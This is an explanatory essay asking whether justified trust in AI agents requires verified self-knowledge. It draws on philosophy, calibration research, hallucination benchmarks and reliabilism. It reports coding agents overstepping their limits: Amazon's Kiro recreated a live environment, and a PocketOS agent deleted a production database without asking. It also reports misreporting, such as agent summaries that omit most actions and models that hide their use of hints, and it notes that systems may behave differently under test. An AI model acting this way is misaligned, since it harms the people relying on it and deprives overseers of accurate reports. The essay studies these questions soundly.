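# Is verified self-knowledge required for justified trust in advanced AI systems?

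## What the question means: trust, self-knowledge and verification

People hand more and more work to artificial intelligence (AI) systems that nobody understands in detail, including the engineers who built them. Philosophers, AI researchers and governments disagree about what would justify this trust. One answer is that a system must have verified self-knowledge. This means that it has accurate information about its own abilities, tendencies and internal states, and that someone has confirmed this information using evidence other than the system's own word. Critics think other kinds of evidence can justify trust without it.

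Most of the argument concerns large language models (the programs behind chatbots) and agents, which are language models that can take actions such as editing files or running commands.

### A company and its coding agent

Suppose a company that sells software over the internet has a coding agent that can write changes, test them and install them in production, the live system that customers use. Until now, an engineer has read every change before it was installed. The company must decide whether to let the agent change production without human review.

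Companies differ on whether people must review code written by AI. At the software firm Intercom, agents drive over 93% of proposed code changes, and Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that an automated reviewer approves over 19% of changes alone. StrongDM, which makes security software, forbids human code review altogether, according to McCarthy (2026) in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. Amazon tightened human review after a series of outages that an internal briefing connected with AI-assisted changes. It told junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for every such change, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, describes one incident in which engineers let Amazon's assistant Kiro alter a live system unsupervised.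 Kiro deleted and recreated the whole environment, which disrupted a service in parts of mainland China for 13 hours. Amazon blames an engineer's over-broad permissions and calls the involvement of AI a coincidence.

The web-hosting firm Vercel gives the most careful figures, in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. A separate AI classifier rates each change as high or low risk, and only low-risk changes may skip human review. Engineers later reverted none of the 671 changes that skipped review and two of the 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed. The true revert rate for unreviewed changes could still be above zero, and Vercel puts the upper end of its 95% confidence interval at 0.6%. The count also leaves out any problems that nobody noticed. Even so, this is decent evidence about low-risk changes to that code, though it should not be extended to the payment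 system.

### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

To rely on something is to act on the assumption that it will perform as expected. People rely on lamps in this sense, and they are disappointed when a lamp fails, but they feel betrayed when a friend gives away a secret. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, survey the philosophical literature and find broad agreement, drawn from cases like these, that trust is reliance plus some "extra factor". There is no agreement on what that factor is.

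On the affective account, to trust someone is to rely on their goodwill, as when a friend keeps a secret because she cares rather than because she fears getting caught. On the normative account, to trust someone is to hold that they *ought* to do the thing and can fairly be blamed if they don't. Both accounts seem to exclude AI, since a program has no goodwill and is a poor target for blame. Philosophers such as Mark Ryan and Joshua Hatherley conclude that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson adds a practical worry that talk of trusting AI gives developers an excuse when their product does harm.

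Other philosophers have looked for a kind of trust that a machine could receive. Georg Starke and colleagues credit AI systems with agency in a very thin sense, like that of a key that helps get doors bolted because it can't be removed from the lock until the door is bolted. It is hard to see how agency that thin could carry an obligation. Philip Nickel bases his account on discretion. A clinician who lets a program settle a question gives it limited authority and expects it to work as it should, while the developers have the duty to make it work. Margit Sutrop says that trust in AI is really trust in the people behind it, though those people cannot always foresee what a learning system will do. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, draw on the African philosophy of Ubuntu and likewise locate trust in long relationships between communities and developers. They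 deny that anyone can design trust into a product and certify it.

Andrea Ferrario and colleagues offer the account that best fits the coding agent. They say trust begins when the person relying on something stops monitoring it. On this account, the company merely relies on its agent while engineers still read every change, and starts to trust it when the company drops that review. Durán and Pozzi object that people rely on plenty of things without checking them, so it is unclear why unmonitored reliance needs a new name. That is a fair objection to the word, but it doesn't make the company's decision any easier.

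Whether self-knowledge matters for trust depends on which account we choose. If the extra factor is goodwill, verified self-knowledge could not supply it, because a system might know precisely what it is going to do and wish nobody well. The question arises only if trust is an attitude that evidence could justify, and the clearest candidate is a willingness to stop checking. Dorsch and Deroy's *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* (2024) goes further and argues that people can match their reliance to an AI system's actual quality without any moral trust, provided they receive information about its reliability in a form they can use.

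Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing being trusted. Either can easily exist without the other. Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist in Britain for over 20 years with no medical qualification, presumably with the trust of many patients. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government advisory body, uses this distinction to define its terms. It describes trust in something untrustworthy as misplaced, and a lack of trust in something trustworthy as unjustified mistrust, which keeps people from using good technology. When trust and trustworthiness are both present, there is "justified trust".

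Taken strictly, that formula would count a company's trust as justified even if the company stopped reviewing its agent's work on a hunch and the agent just happened to be excellent. CDEI plainly wants more than this, because most of its roadmap is about how an organisation finds out whether a system deserves trust and how it communicates the evidence to people who cannot check for themselves. A better definition is that trust is justified when the person holds it on evidence good enough for the stakes. A company's trust can then be justified even if the agent later fails. The company can also be justified in trusting an agent with style sheets but not in trusting the same agent with payments.

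Such evidence can be hard to get. The UK government wants independent firms to verify AI systems, but according to its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), these firms often cannot get the data and models they need because their clients guard commercial secrets.

### How language models work, briefly

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text, one piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are stored numbers, often billions of them. During training, a program sets the weights by having the model predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text and adjusting them after each attempt to make the next prediction slightly better. What the model learns about the world is stored in the weights, which normally stay fixed once people start using it. Activations are the numbers the model computes while turning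 a particular input into an output, and they change with every input.

Developers adjust a trained model by fine-tuning it, which is a shorter round of training on chosen examples. Fine-tuning can turn a general text predictor into a coding assistant, for example. Changing all the model's weights takes a lot of computing power, so researchers often leave them unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they can attach to the model and remove.

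Interpretability researchers use a model's weights and activations to try to work out what the model represents and computes. One simple method is to train a much smaller program to predict, from a model's activations, whether the statement the model is processing is true. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) notes that such programs do well above chance.

Nothing in training makes a model a reliable source about itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) observes that training does not select for accurate self-models, but leaves open the possibility that fine-tuning could install them. A model has also absorbed a great deal of writing about people and other AI systems, so it can easily talk fluently about itself whether or not what it says is true.

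### Four things a system might know about itself

One reason to connect trust with self-knowledge comes from trust in human experts. The philosopher John Hardwig held that to trust an expert well, a layperson must believe that the expert is truthful and recognises where their expertise ends. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) apply this to AI in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, asking that agents recognise the limits of their knowledge and be honest about them. They add that behaving this way reliably is enough, whatever happens inside the system. But a system could know other things about itself besides these limits, and a coding agent might be well informed about one aspect of itself and very poorly informed about another.

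An agent that knows its own competence can tell, before it moves a customer database to a new format, whether it will succeed. Where right answers exist, this is straightforward to check: the system predicts whether it will succeed, then tries, and testers compare the prediction with the result. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, has a model answer a question and then, in a separate turn, say yes or no to whether it was able to answer correctly. The separate turn is meant to keep the reasoning behind the answer from influencing the verdict. A raw score can mislead. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten and always predicts success is right about itself 90% of the time, but its predictions are useless because its confidence doesn't drop on the jobs it will fail.

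**Behavioural dispositions** are facts about what a system tends to do, such as whether an agent skips tests when a task drags on. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts that after Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of insecure code, it could state "The code I write is insecure". Verifying such a statement means running the model on many cases and counting how often the behaviour occurs. *Strangers to Themselves* points out that models resemble one another, so a model that just described the average model would get much of its own behaviour right. A better test is to ask the model how far it departs from a typical model, and in which direction.

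An agent's current internal states may include registering that a command points at the live database rather than the test copy, or that somebody is testing it. Behaviour alone will not settle either, so the verifier needs access to the activations. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses concept injection, in which the experimenter adds the activation pattern of a known concept to a running model and asks what the model notices. The experimenter therefore knows the right answer in advance. Lindsey acknowledges that it is unclear how far results from this artificial set-up carry over to ordinary use. There is also dispute over whether success would count as introspection, or whether introspection requires more than a causal link between state and report.

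**The causes of a decision.** In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car-rental firms. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* reports the agent's explanation that it had chosen to "fix the credential mismatch" without asking and had violated every principle it had been given. A model could have written the same explanation from the session record alone, as any outsider could. To find out whether the mismatch caused the deletion, an investigator would have to rerun the episode with matching credentials and see whether the agent still deleted the database.

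The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when experimenters planted hints to the answer in a question, models used the hints but mentioned doing so in only a minority of the reasoning they wrote out. It also cites Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 experiments, in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. Psychologists call such an account a confabulation, meaning that it is plausible but does not come from the facts it describes.

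In all four cases, the verifier may have to establish both whether a self-report is accurate and where it came from. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reviews evidence that models know things about themselves, along with findings that apparent self-knowledge may not require access to the model's own internals. For many purposes, if the agent correctly forecasts its own failures, it hardly matters to the company whether it used introspection or general knowledge of coding agents. The source begins to matter when conditions change, because a report caused by the state it describes will change with that state, while a generalisation that happened to be right won't.

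A system can also contain information that it does not report. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* distinguishes containing information from reporting it, so a bad self-report does not prove that the information is missing. The agent's activations might carry a usable signal that a change is faulty even as it tells the engineer that nothing is wrong.

Whatever the object, the check has to come from outside. Coding agents usually finish a job with a written summary, and the surrounding software keeps its own log of every command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the two across 5,851 real sessions and found that the summaries mentioned about one action in eleven. An engineer who reads only the summary therefore sees very little of what the agent did, though leaving things out is not lying and a summary ought to be short. The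 researchers also tried using a language model to measure how often the summaries made false claims. The model accepted 66 of a sample of 99 claims, but only 36 were accepted in hand coding, so they drew no conclusion from that measure. This disagreement is a useful warning for anyone who plans to use one AI system to vouch for another. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* raises the same concern about StrongDM, where builder and inspector may share blind spots.

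### What "required" could mean

The claim that justified trust requires verified self-knowledge can be anything from absurd to nearly trivial, depending on how much "required" covers.

The question might be whether relying on a system at all requires it to have verified self-knowledge. The answer to that is no, because people are right to rely on lamps, which know nothing about themselves. Vercel's arrangement shows that this holds for AI too. A separate classifier and rules written by people identify dangerous changes, so the agent that produced the code need not know which changes are dangerous.

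A more modest claim is that verified self-knowledge is required only for relying on what a system says about itself. If the company skips review whenever the agent says it is confident, it is hard to deny that the company needs some reason to think those statements are accurate. It remains open whether the company must first establish that the agent knows itself in general, or may check each statement against logs and tests as it comes.

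Another claim is that self-knowledge becomes necessary where the stakes are high and testing is impossible. Vercel's figures show how quickly testing becomes impractical. It merges roughly 230 changes a week without a human reviewer, so a failure rate of 0.6%, the highest rate consistent with its data, would still mean more than one bad change a week. That is tolerable if the errors are cosmetic. But if a bad change meant losing the customer database, the company might want odds of one in 100,000. By the same formula, it would need about 380,000 changes in a row without a failure, which would take more than thirty years at Vercel's pace. The agent would be obsolete long before then. A system that recognises a test may also behave differently during it, so even a very long record may not reflect how it behaves otherwise. Trust would then need some basis other than a record. The hardest part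 of the dispute is whether self-knowledge could provide that basis, and whether only self-knowledge could.

Finally, someone might say that verified self-knowledge is useful but not required. Almost everybody can accept this, because an agent that flags its own doubtful changes saves reviewers time. The only remaining disagreement is about how much weight to give the flags relative to other evidence.

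So the two readings worth arguing over are about self-reports and about high-stakes situations that testing cannot reach. Four views give competing answers. The self-knowledge view holds that the company may stop checking only when it has verified that the agent knows its own limits, dispositions and states. *Imagining and building wise machines*, by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, takes a related position, putting a system's management of its own thinking at the centre of wise AI. The reliability view, which derives from the theory of knowledge called reliabilism, holds that a good enough record of performance justifies trust whatever the agent knows about itself. The inspection view holds that the company should look directly at the agent's weights and activations and need not ask the agent anything. The corroboration view holds that the company may treat the agent's statements about itself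 as evidence, like a witness's statements, so long as outside checks support them.

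## The case that self-knowledge is required

Three arguments support the view that a company should keep checking its agent until it has verified that the agent knows itself. They concern mistakes the agent could flag, the honesty of what it says about itself, and situations nobody has tested. Each requires a different kind of self-knowledge, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

### Deciding which answers to check

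Every useful system makes mistakes, so anyone who relies on one has to decide which outputs to use and which to check. Overall accuracy doesn't help with this decision. If an agent gets 95 out of 100 database changes right, the engineer on duty still can't tell from that figure whether tonight's change is one of the other five. She needs a signal that tends to differ between good and bad changes. According to this argument, the agent is in the best position to supply that signal because it did the work. She can therefore rely on it selectively only if it knows when it is likely to be wrong and tells her.

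Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, apply this reasoning to cancer diagnosis. On some MRI scans of the prostate, cancer shows up as bright patches in one zone and dark patches in another. An AI system might apply one zone's rule to the other with great confidence. When a doctor disagrees with the system about a particular patient, the system's confidence is useful only to the extent that it is usually higher when the system is right. Lee and colleagues build on a 2010 experiment by Bahrami and colleagues, in which pairs of people looked for an odd pattern in two displays and talked it over when they disagreed. The results best fit a model in which partners tell each other how sure they are. Conferring helped when the partners saw about equally well, but did harm when one saw much better than the other.

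A system's confidence can be good or bad in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. When a well-calibrated system gives many answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

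Suppose system A is right on 80 of 100 cases and reports 80% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 20 wrong answers. System B is right on only 70 cases. It reports high confidence on 60 cases and gets 57 of them right, and it reports low confidence on the other 40 and gets 13 right.

A person who is right 70% of the time can improve on B's score by taking over the 40 cases B is unsure about. She gets 28 of them right and B gets 57 of the others right, so together they score 85. She can't improve on A's score this way, because whichever cases she takes are in effect a random sample, on which A would have been right 80% of the time. Taking them over would lower the score on average, so her best policy is to leave A alone and accept 80, which is worse than the result she gets with B, even though B is less accurate on its own.

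This assumes that she is still right 70% of the time on the cases B finds hard, but those cases may well be hard for her too. If her accuracy on them is *h*, the pair gets 57 + 40*h*, which beats A only when *h* is above 57.5%.

B's AUC is about 0.86, and it would stay the same even if B were badly overconfident. If B labelled its sure answers "99%" and its unsure ones "90%", the person could still score 85 once she had learned how often answers with each label were right. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) draws the same contrast between poor calibration, which leads people to misread a confidence score, and zero sensitivity, which means the score carries no information about whether an answer is right. Calibration is also easier to fix, because engineers can often rescale the scores afterwards by comparing them with results.

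In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) tested whether people really benefit. Their 110 participants watched three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was the most common. Unaided, they were right 55% of the time. After each judgement, they saw an AI assistant's answer and confidence, and could change their mind. Different groups had different assistants.

| Assistant's accuracy | Assistant's sensitivity (AUC) | People's accuracy with its help |
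|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 78% |

An assistant no better at the task than the participants, but with nearly perfect sensitivity, raised their score to 78%. A more accurate assistant with uninformative confidence got them only to 67%. But the conditions were favourable. Participants could learn how far to believe the assistant because they saw the correct answer after each of their 100 trials, and few jobs give feedback that quickly.

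In Li and Steyvers's mathematical model, a person who can only guess should always take the AI's answer, so sensitivity makes no difference. This looks like the normal case if AI systems surpass the people who use them. But the model only lets the person choose between her own answer and the AI's. An engineer can also leave the database alone until tomorrow or ask another system, so a warning is useful to her even if she could not have done the work herself.

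Lee and colleagues call sensitivity "the key" to calibrating trust and write that AI "must" report on it. Elsewhere they say only that it will "likely" play a critical role. They also leave open whether the system doing the task or a separate program should report it, so they do not claim that a system needs self-knowledge.

Stephen Fleming, a neuroscientist at University College London whose methods much of this research borrows, makes an even weaker claim. In BrainFacts' *Brain, Think on Thyself*, an interview about human self-awareness, he says researchers score a person's metacognition by comparing confidence with performance trial by trial. He suggests that slight overconfidence combined with good sensitivity can be powerful, which is a human version of an overconfident system B. His Scientific American article *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?* describes IBM's Watson, which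 beat two *Jeopardy!* champions in 2011. Watson computed a confidence rating for each answer and used it to decide whether to buzz. The example shows that such a rating can be useful, but Fleming does not argue that trust depends on it.

### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing firm, runs AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of hard factual questions that a model may decline to answer. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the percentage of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to get right, including those it declined or answered only in part. This is roughly how often a model guesses when it does not know.

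The rate varies widely among leading models. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' October 2026 edition, puts it at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. The September and October figures are not strictly comparable, because the October edition left out questions that had become too easy.

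Two of the October results come close to a real A and B. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, with 68% of answers right, but its net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) was only 46. It therefore got about 22% wrong, so it guessed on roughly seven in ten of the questions it could not answer. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and guessed on only 11% of the questions it could not answer, which implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Someone with a good reference library might prefer Carbon, because it declines to answer most of the questions it would get wrong, and she can look those up.

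Models have improved quickly on this measure. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best were right only slightly more often than wrong.

A model's rate of wrong answers does not prove whether it can recognise its limits. A model that declined every question would score 0%, and one with a high rate may have been trained to answer even when it was unsure. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that training on human feedback made GPT-4's calibration worse, possibly because the programs that score answers during such training give higher scores to confident ones. Models asked to state their confidence mostly overstate it.

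Better tools can also reduce errors without improving self-knowledge. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes an early 2026 test that used realistic conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, gave false information in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. On the research questions, search nearly stopped the model from citing sources that did not exist, but it still often cited real sources for claims they did not contain.

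Buyers should be careful about whose figures they use. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% a few hours later. OpenAI said it had made fixes so the numbers reflected its best estimate. Neither figure can measure the same thing as Artificial Analysis's 51%.

Sensitivity is hard to measure, even for researchers with no commercial interest. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) points out that the usual calibration scores mix how much a model knows with how well its confidence tracks what it knows. An earlier version of the paper used a standard correction from psychology, but that correction assumes a choice between two options. On open-ended questions, it pushes every model's score towards the ideal value of 1, regardless of how well the model's confidence tracks what it knows.

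### A predictor with no self-knowledge

The argument from limits shows that the engineer needs warnings, but it only assumes that they must come from the agent. A separate program might learn to predict the agent's mistakes from its past work, as an insurer predicts accidents without asking drivers how safe they feel. Participants in Li and Steyvers's experiment benefited even though the researchers, not the assistants, set how well each assistant's confidence matched the accuracy of its answers.

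Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this objection in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They trained two large models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict their own and each other's success on exam questions. When the models saw only the question, each predicted the other's success about as well as its own. When they also saw the answer, Qwen judged Llama's answers more accurately than Llama did, apparently because Qwen knew more of the right answers.

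The researchers then trained a much smaller model on a record of which questions eight models had got right and wrong. It predicted whether Llama3.1-8B's exam answers were right with an AUC of 0.89, against 0.81 for Llama3.1-8B's own stated confidence. On a task closer to the coding agent's work, turning plain questions into database queries, it scored 0.93, against 0.89 for Llama's own estimate of whether it was right. A company that has logged which changes it had to undo could train a similar model.

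Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues reply in *Masked by Consensus* (2026) that such comparisons can hide what a model knows about itself. The same questions tend to be hard for different models. Pairs of the three models they studied were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. A predictor built on one model can therefore predict well whether another will answer correctly, just by detecting which questions are hard.

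To get round this, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict a model's success from either its own activations or another model's. They scored the classifiers only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the classifiers that read the model's own activations did better in every comparison, by about 5%. They had no advantage on mathematics, probably because models differ in which facts they have memorised, while a difficult calculation is difficult for all of them.

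So these models did contain a little information about their own mistakes that outsiders lacked. The models were small by current standards, so this advantage could be larger or smaller in the best systems. But the finding does not support the claim that the agent itself must report its likely errors, because the researchers extracted the information with a classifier and never asked the models how confident they were. The argument from limits shows only that selective reliance needs a good error signal from some source.

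### Telling the truth about oneself

A different argument starts from the questions people ask an agent about itself, such as whether it is sure, or why it chose one fix over another. The company can rely on the answers only if they are regularly true, and not by luck. For that, something must tie the answers to the facts about the agent, so the agent must have accurate information about itself. Without it, the agent can be sincere and still mislead. For example, an agent asked whether it takes extra care with payment code might say yes because careful programmers do, even though it treats payment code like any other.

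An agent without self-knowledge can still be honest if it declines to answer. Its developers could train it to reply, whenever anyone asks for its reasons, that it has no reliable way of knowing them. That would often be an improvement, but it gives the engineer nothing to act on. To answer some questions about itself and correctly decline others, the agent must know which ones it can answer.

The engineer might instead check each statement against the logs. She would then be relying on the logs, so the argument would not apply to her. It succeeds only against someone who wants to take the agent's word, and in that case it is very hard to fault.

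An AI system can meet the self-knowledge requirement without introspection, because it can learn about itself from others, as a person learns her blood type from a laboratory. If testers find that an agent fails at one in eight database migrations, they can put that figure in its instructions, and the agent can then report it truthfully. Self-knowledge would not be enough for honesty, because an agent that knows its own habits could still misreport them.

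Johnson and colleagues come closest to claiming strict necessity here. Most of their case for "wise" machines is about benefits, described with words like "would" and "likely", but on explanation they write that all theories agree metacognition is "necessary for justifying decisions to ourselves and others". Yet they take seriously the view that human explanations are stories people work out afterwards from their own behaviour, often wrongly. On that view, an AI that explained itself would also have to compose a useful narrative about its actions, which Johnson and colleagues count as metacognition. So they call the ability to produce a justification necessary, but that justification may be false, and the honesty argument requires a true one.

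### Situations that nobody tested

The remaining argument is the most relevant to advanced systems, because it applies where a record of past results runs out. It has four premises:

1. Tests cover a small part of what an agent will meet.
2. Good results in tested situations are weak evidence about situations that differ from them in important ways.
3. Something must therefore notice, while the agent is working, that it has moved outside what the tests covered.
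4. Often only the agent is there to notice.

While speeding up a slow search, the coding agent might find that two customers share an account number, left over from a merger years ago. No test covered this case. A good engineer would stop and ask someone. The company can let the agent work on the database unsupervised only if the agent would do the same.

An external predictor is weakest when it has to predict an event without precedent. The predictor that Xiao and colleagues built carried over well to models it had never seen, but less well to new sets of questions. They could correct its scores with a small sample of results, about 5% of the new set, but no such sample exists for an event that has never happened.

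Johnson and colleagues emphasize unfamiliar situations. One of their examples of wisdom is a world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague because the colleague knows the patient's history better. They say a wise AI would likewise become less confident in novel circumstances, and a good model of itself would help it anticipate failures. These claims concern the usefulness of self-knowledge rather than its necessity. They also advise introducing such systems slowly, since no test beforehand can replace experience. Slow introduction partly substitutes for self-knowledge, because people find the surprises while the stakes are still low.

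The problem with this argument is that noticing one's limits is an ability like any other, and testers can examine it only in the situations they think of. If a system's good results on tested database changes are weak evidence of how it will handle strange ones, then its good warnings on tested changes are also weak evidence of how well it will warn about strange ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives this worry some support, reporting that metacognitive sensitivity varies with the task and the subject. The most dangerous cases may also seem familiar to the system. A system that applied the wrong rule to a prostate scan would have no reason to flag the scan as unusual.

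Defenders can partly answer this. Testers can leave out whole categories of problem while they develop an agent, then see whether it stops more often when it meets them. Animal researchers use a similar method, which Fleming describes in Scientific American. The psychologist David Smith trained a dolphin called Natua to press one lever for a high sound and another for a low one, then added a third lever that brought up an easier trial. Natua learned to use the third lever only when the sounds were hard to tell apart. If an agent reliably stopped on one unfamiliar category after another, the company would have some reason to expect it to stop on the next. The agent could also err on the side of stopping, because an unnecessary question usually takes a few minutes and losing a database is far worse. But this evidence still comes from a record, in this case of when the agent stopped rather than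 the usual record of how well it did the work.

A simpler objection to the fourth premise is that software can require a person's approval before any command that deletes customer data. The software does not have to recognise an unusual situation, because it stops every such command. This takes time and catches only the kinds of harm that somebody foresaw, but it does not rely on the agent.

Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) assert necessity most firmly, in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*. They argue that AI systems increasingly have to govern their own activity when evidence is missing or uncertainty is high. They say proper self-governance "requires" metacognition and is "impossible" to specify, design or evaluate unless its purpose, its procedures and the setting in which people use it fit together. They describe a loop in which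 a system detects a sign of trouble, interprets it, changes course, and applies the lesson to later work. Displaying a confidence score does not count unless the score affects what happens next.

But Ji and colleagues define metacognition very broadly. They allow separate verifiers, memory stores and other tools to carry out parts of the loop, and they say metacognition does not mean conscious introspection or human-like access to mental states. On that definition, Vercel's separate risk classifier supplies much of what they require, regardless of what the coding agent knows about its own limits.

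## The case that a record of reliability is enough

A company that uses a separate risk classifier, or requires a person to approve every deletion, can rely on its coding agent without learning what the agent knows about itself. Proponents of the reliability view generalise from such cases. They argue that people who have good evidence that a system usually gets things right don't need to know what it knows about itself or understand how it works.

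### Internalism and externalism

Philosophers had a version of this dispute long before it arose about AI. Internalists hold that whatever justifies a belief must be available to the person who holds it, as evidence she could cite. Externalists hold that justification can depend on facts she knows nothing about. The best-known externalist theory is Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, from 1979, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A toddler who recognises her grandmother can't say which features she relied on. But recognising familiar faces is a reliable process, so on Goldman's theory her belief is justified.

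Internalists reply that a reliable process is sometimes not enough. Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant with no evidence that he has this power. One day Norman becomes convinced, correctly, that the President is in New York, but it seems irrational of him to believe it.

Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, applies externalism to software under the name "computational reliabilism". A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if it came from a reliable algorithmic system, meaning one whose outputs are usually true, in the sense of adequate for the purpose at hand. A draft of the same chapter, Durán (2025), referred only to a reliable "algorithm". The published wording includes the people and procedures around the code, so the company's tests and engineers count towards reliability along with the agent.

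Durán also calls the rival view internalist, but means that justification comes from surveying the algorithm's inner workings, whereas BonJour requires reasons in the believer's own mind. An engineer who can cite a year of logs has such reasons even if she knows nothing about the agent's inner workings. A company with no such evidence is in Norman's position. Taken literally, Durán's definition covers a company that is merely lucky in its agent, as does CDEI's formula for justified trust. To guide the company, the view has to be that *evidence* of reliability is enough.

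### What counts as evidence of reliability

Durán calls such evidence "reliability indicators". Durán and Nico Formanek listed four for computer simulations in 2018, and *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applies the list to medicine. The first indicator pairs verification, which compares a program's answers with known solutions, with validation, which compares them with experimental data. The second, robustness analysis, checks whether a result reflects the core of a model or an accident of how it was built. The other two are a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations and the judgement of experts. Durán's 2026 chapter sorts a longer list into three groups: technical performance, the use of sound scientific concepts and expertise, and scrutiny by wider communities, for instance through attempts to replicate results.

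On this view, reliability therefore requires more than a good score. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a program to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It reached an AUC of 0.95 on about 1,850 ID photographs, and the result held up when they tested for memorisation of the examples. Durán nevertheless calls the program unreliable, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the program took no account of either. Durán also treats reliability as a propensity, meaning that a reliable system *would* usually get things right across an appropriate range of cases, including cases it is never given. A track record is evidence of that propensity, but other evidence can outweigh it.

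The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, shows how indicators can count against a system. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to stop a software fault from harming a patient. Anyone who had looked into these problems before the machine hurt anyone could have known it was unsafe.

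Relying on a system's record of reliability doesn't require anyone to understand its mechanism. Durán and Jongsma imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses and say staff can be justified in trusting a dose because the program is reliable. They object to using a second program to explain the first, because the second is opaque too and might misdescribe the first, so someone would then have to explain the second.

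This argument is too quick, because people can often test an explanation without a further explanation. If the second program attributes a low dose to poor kidney function, staff can change the kidney reading and see whether the dose changes too. Durán and Jongsma also waver, saying first that computational reliabilism does not require transparency and later that transparency is necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. A more defensible claim is that understanding the mechanism is one useful kind of evidence, and that other kinds can make up for its absence.

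Doctors have long used treatments that they know work but can't fully explain. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), by the philosopher Alex John London, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of why it works. London argues that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, explaining a result can matter less than being able to produce it and verify its accuracy. A convincing explanation can even lead doctors to use harmful treatments. In the 1980s they gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, on the reasonable theory that such heartbeats lead to sudden death. When researchers compared two of the drugs with a placebo, patients taking the drugs died at a higher rate.

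Even an accurate prediction doesn't determine what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe a program that reliably predicts which premature babies will develop a dangerous infection. One doctor might give antibiotics at once, while another might wait for symptoms because the antibiotics have side effects. Similarly, the company might know that a database change has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing data and still have to decide whether to run it.

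### How well people know themselves

Passengers trust pilots because pilots have passed tests, flown many hours and keep passing checks. Nobody first verifies that a pilot can accurately describe her own thinking. Wilson and Dunn, in *Self-Knowledge*, list motor learning among the mental processes that consciousness cannot reach, so an excellent pilot may have little idea how she lands a plane. If people often misunderstand themselves and others rightly trust them anyway, it is hard to see why a machine should need verified self-knowledge to be trusted.

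The classic evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

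In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Some pairs were meant to prompt a later answer. For example, "ocean–moon" might lead students to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Eight such pairs raised the rate of the prompted answers from 10% to 20%. The students nearly always gave other reasons for their answers, such as that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

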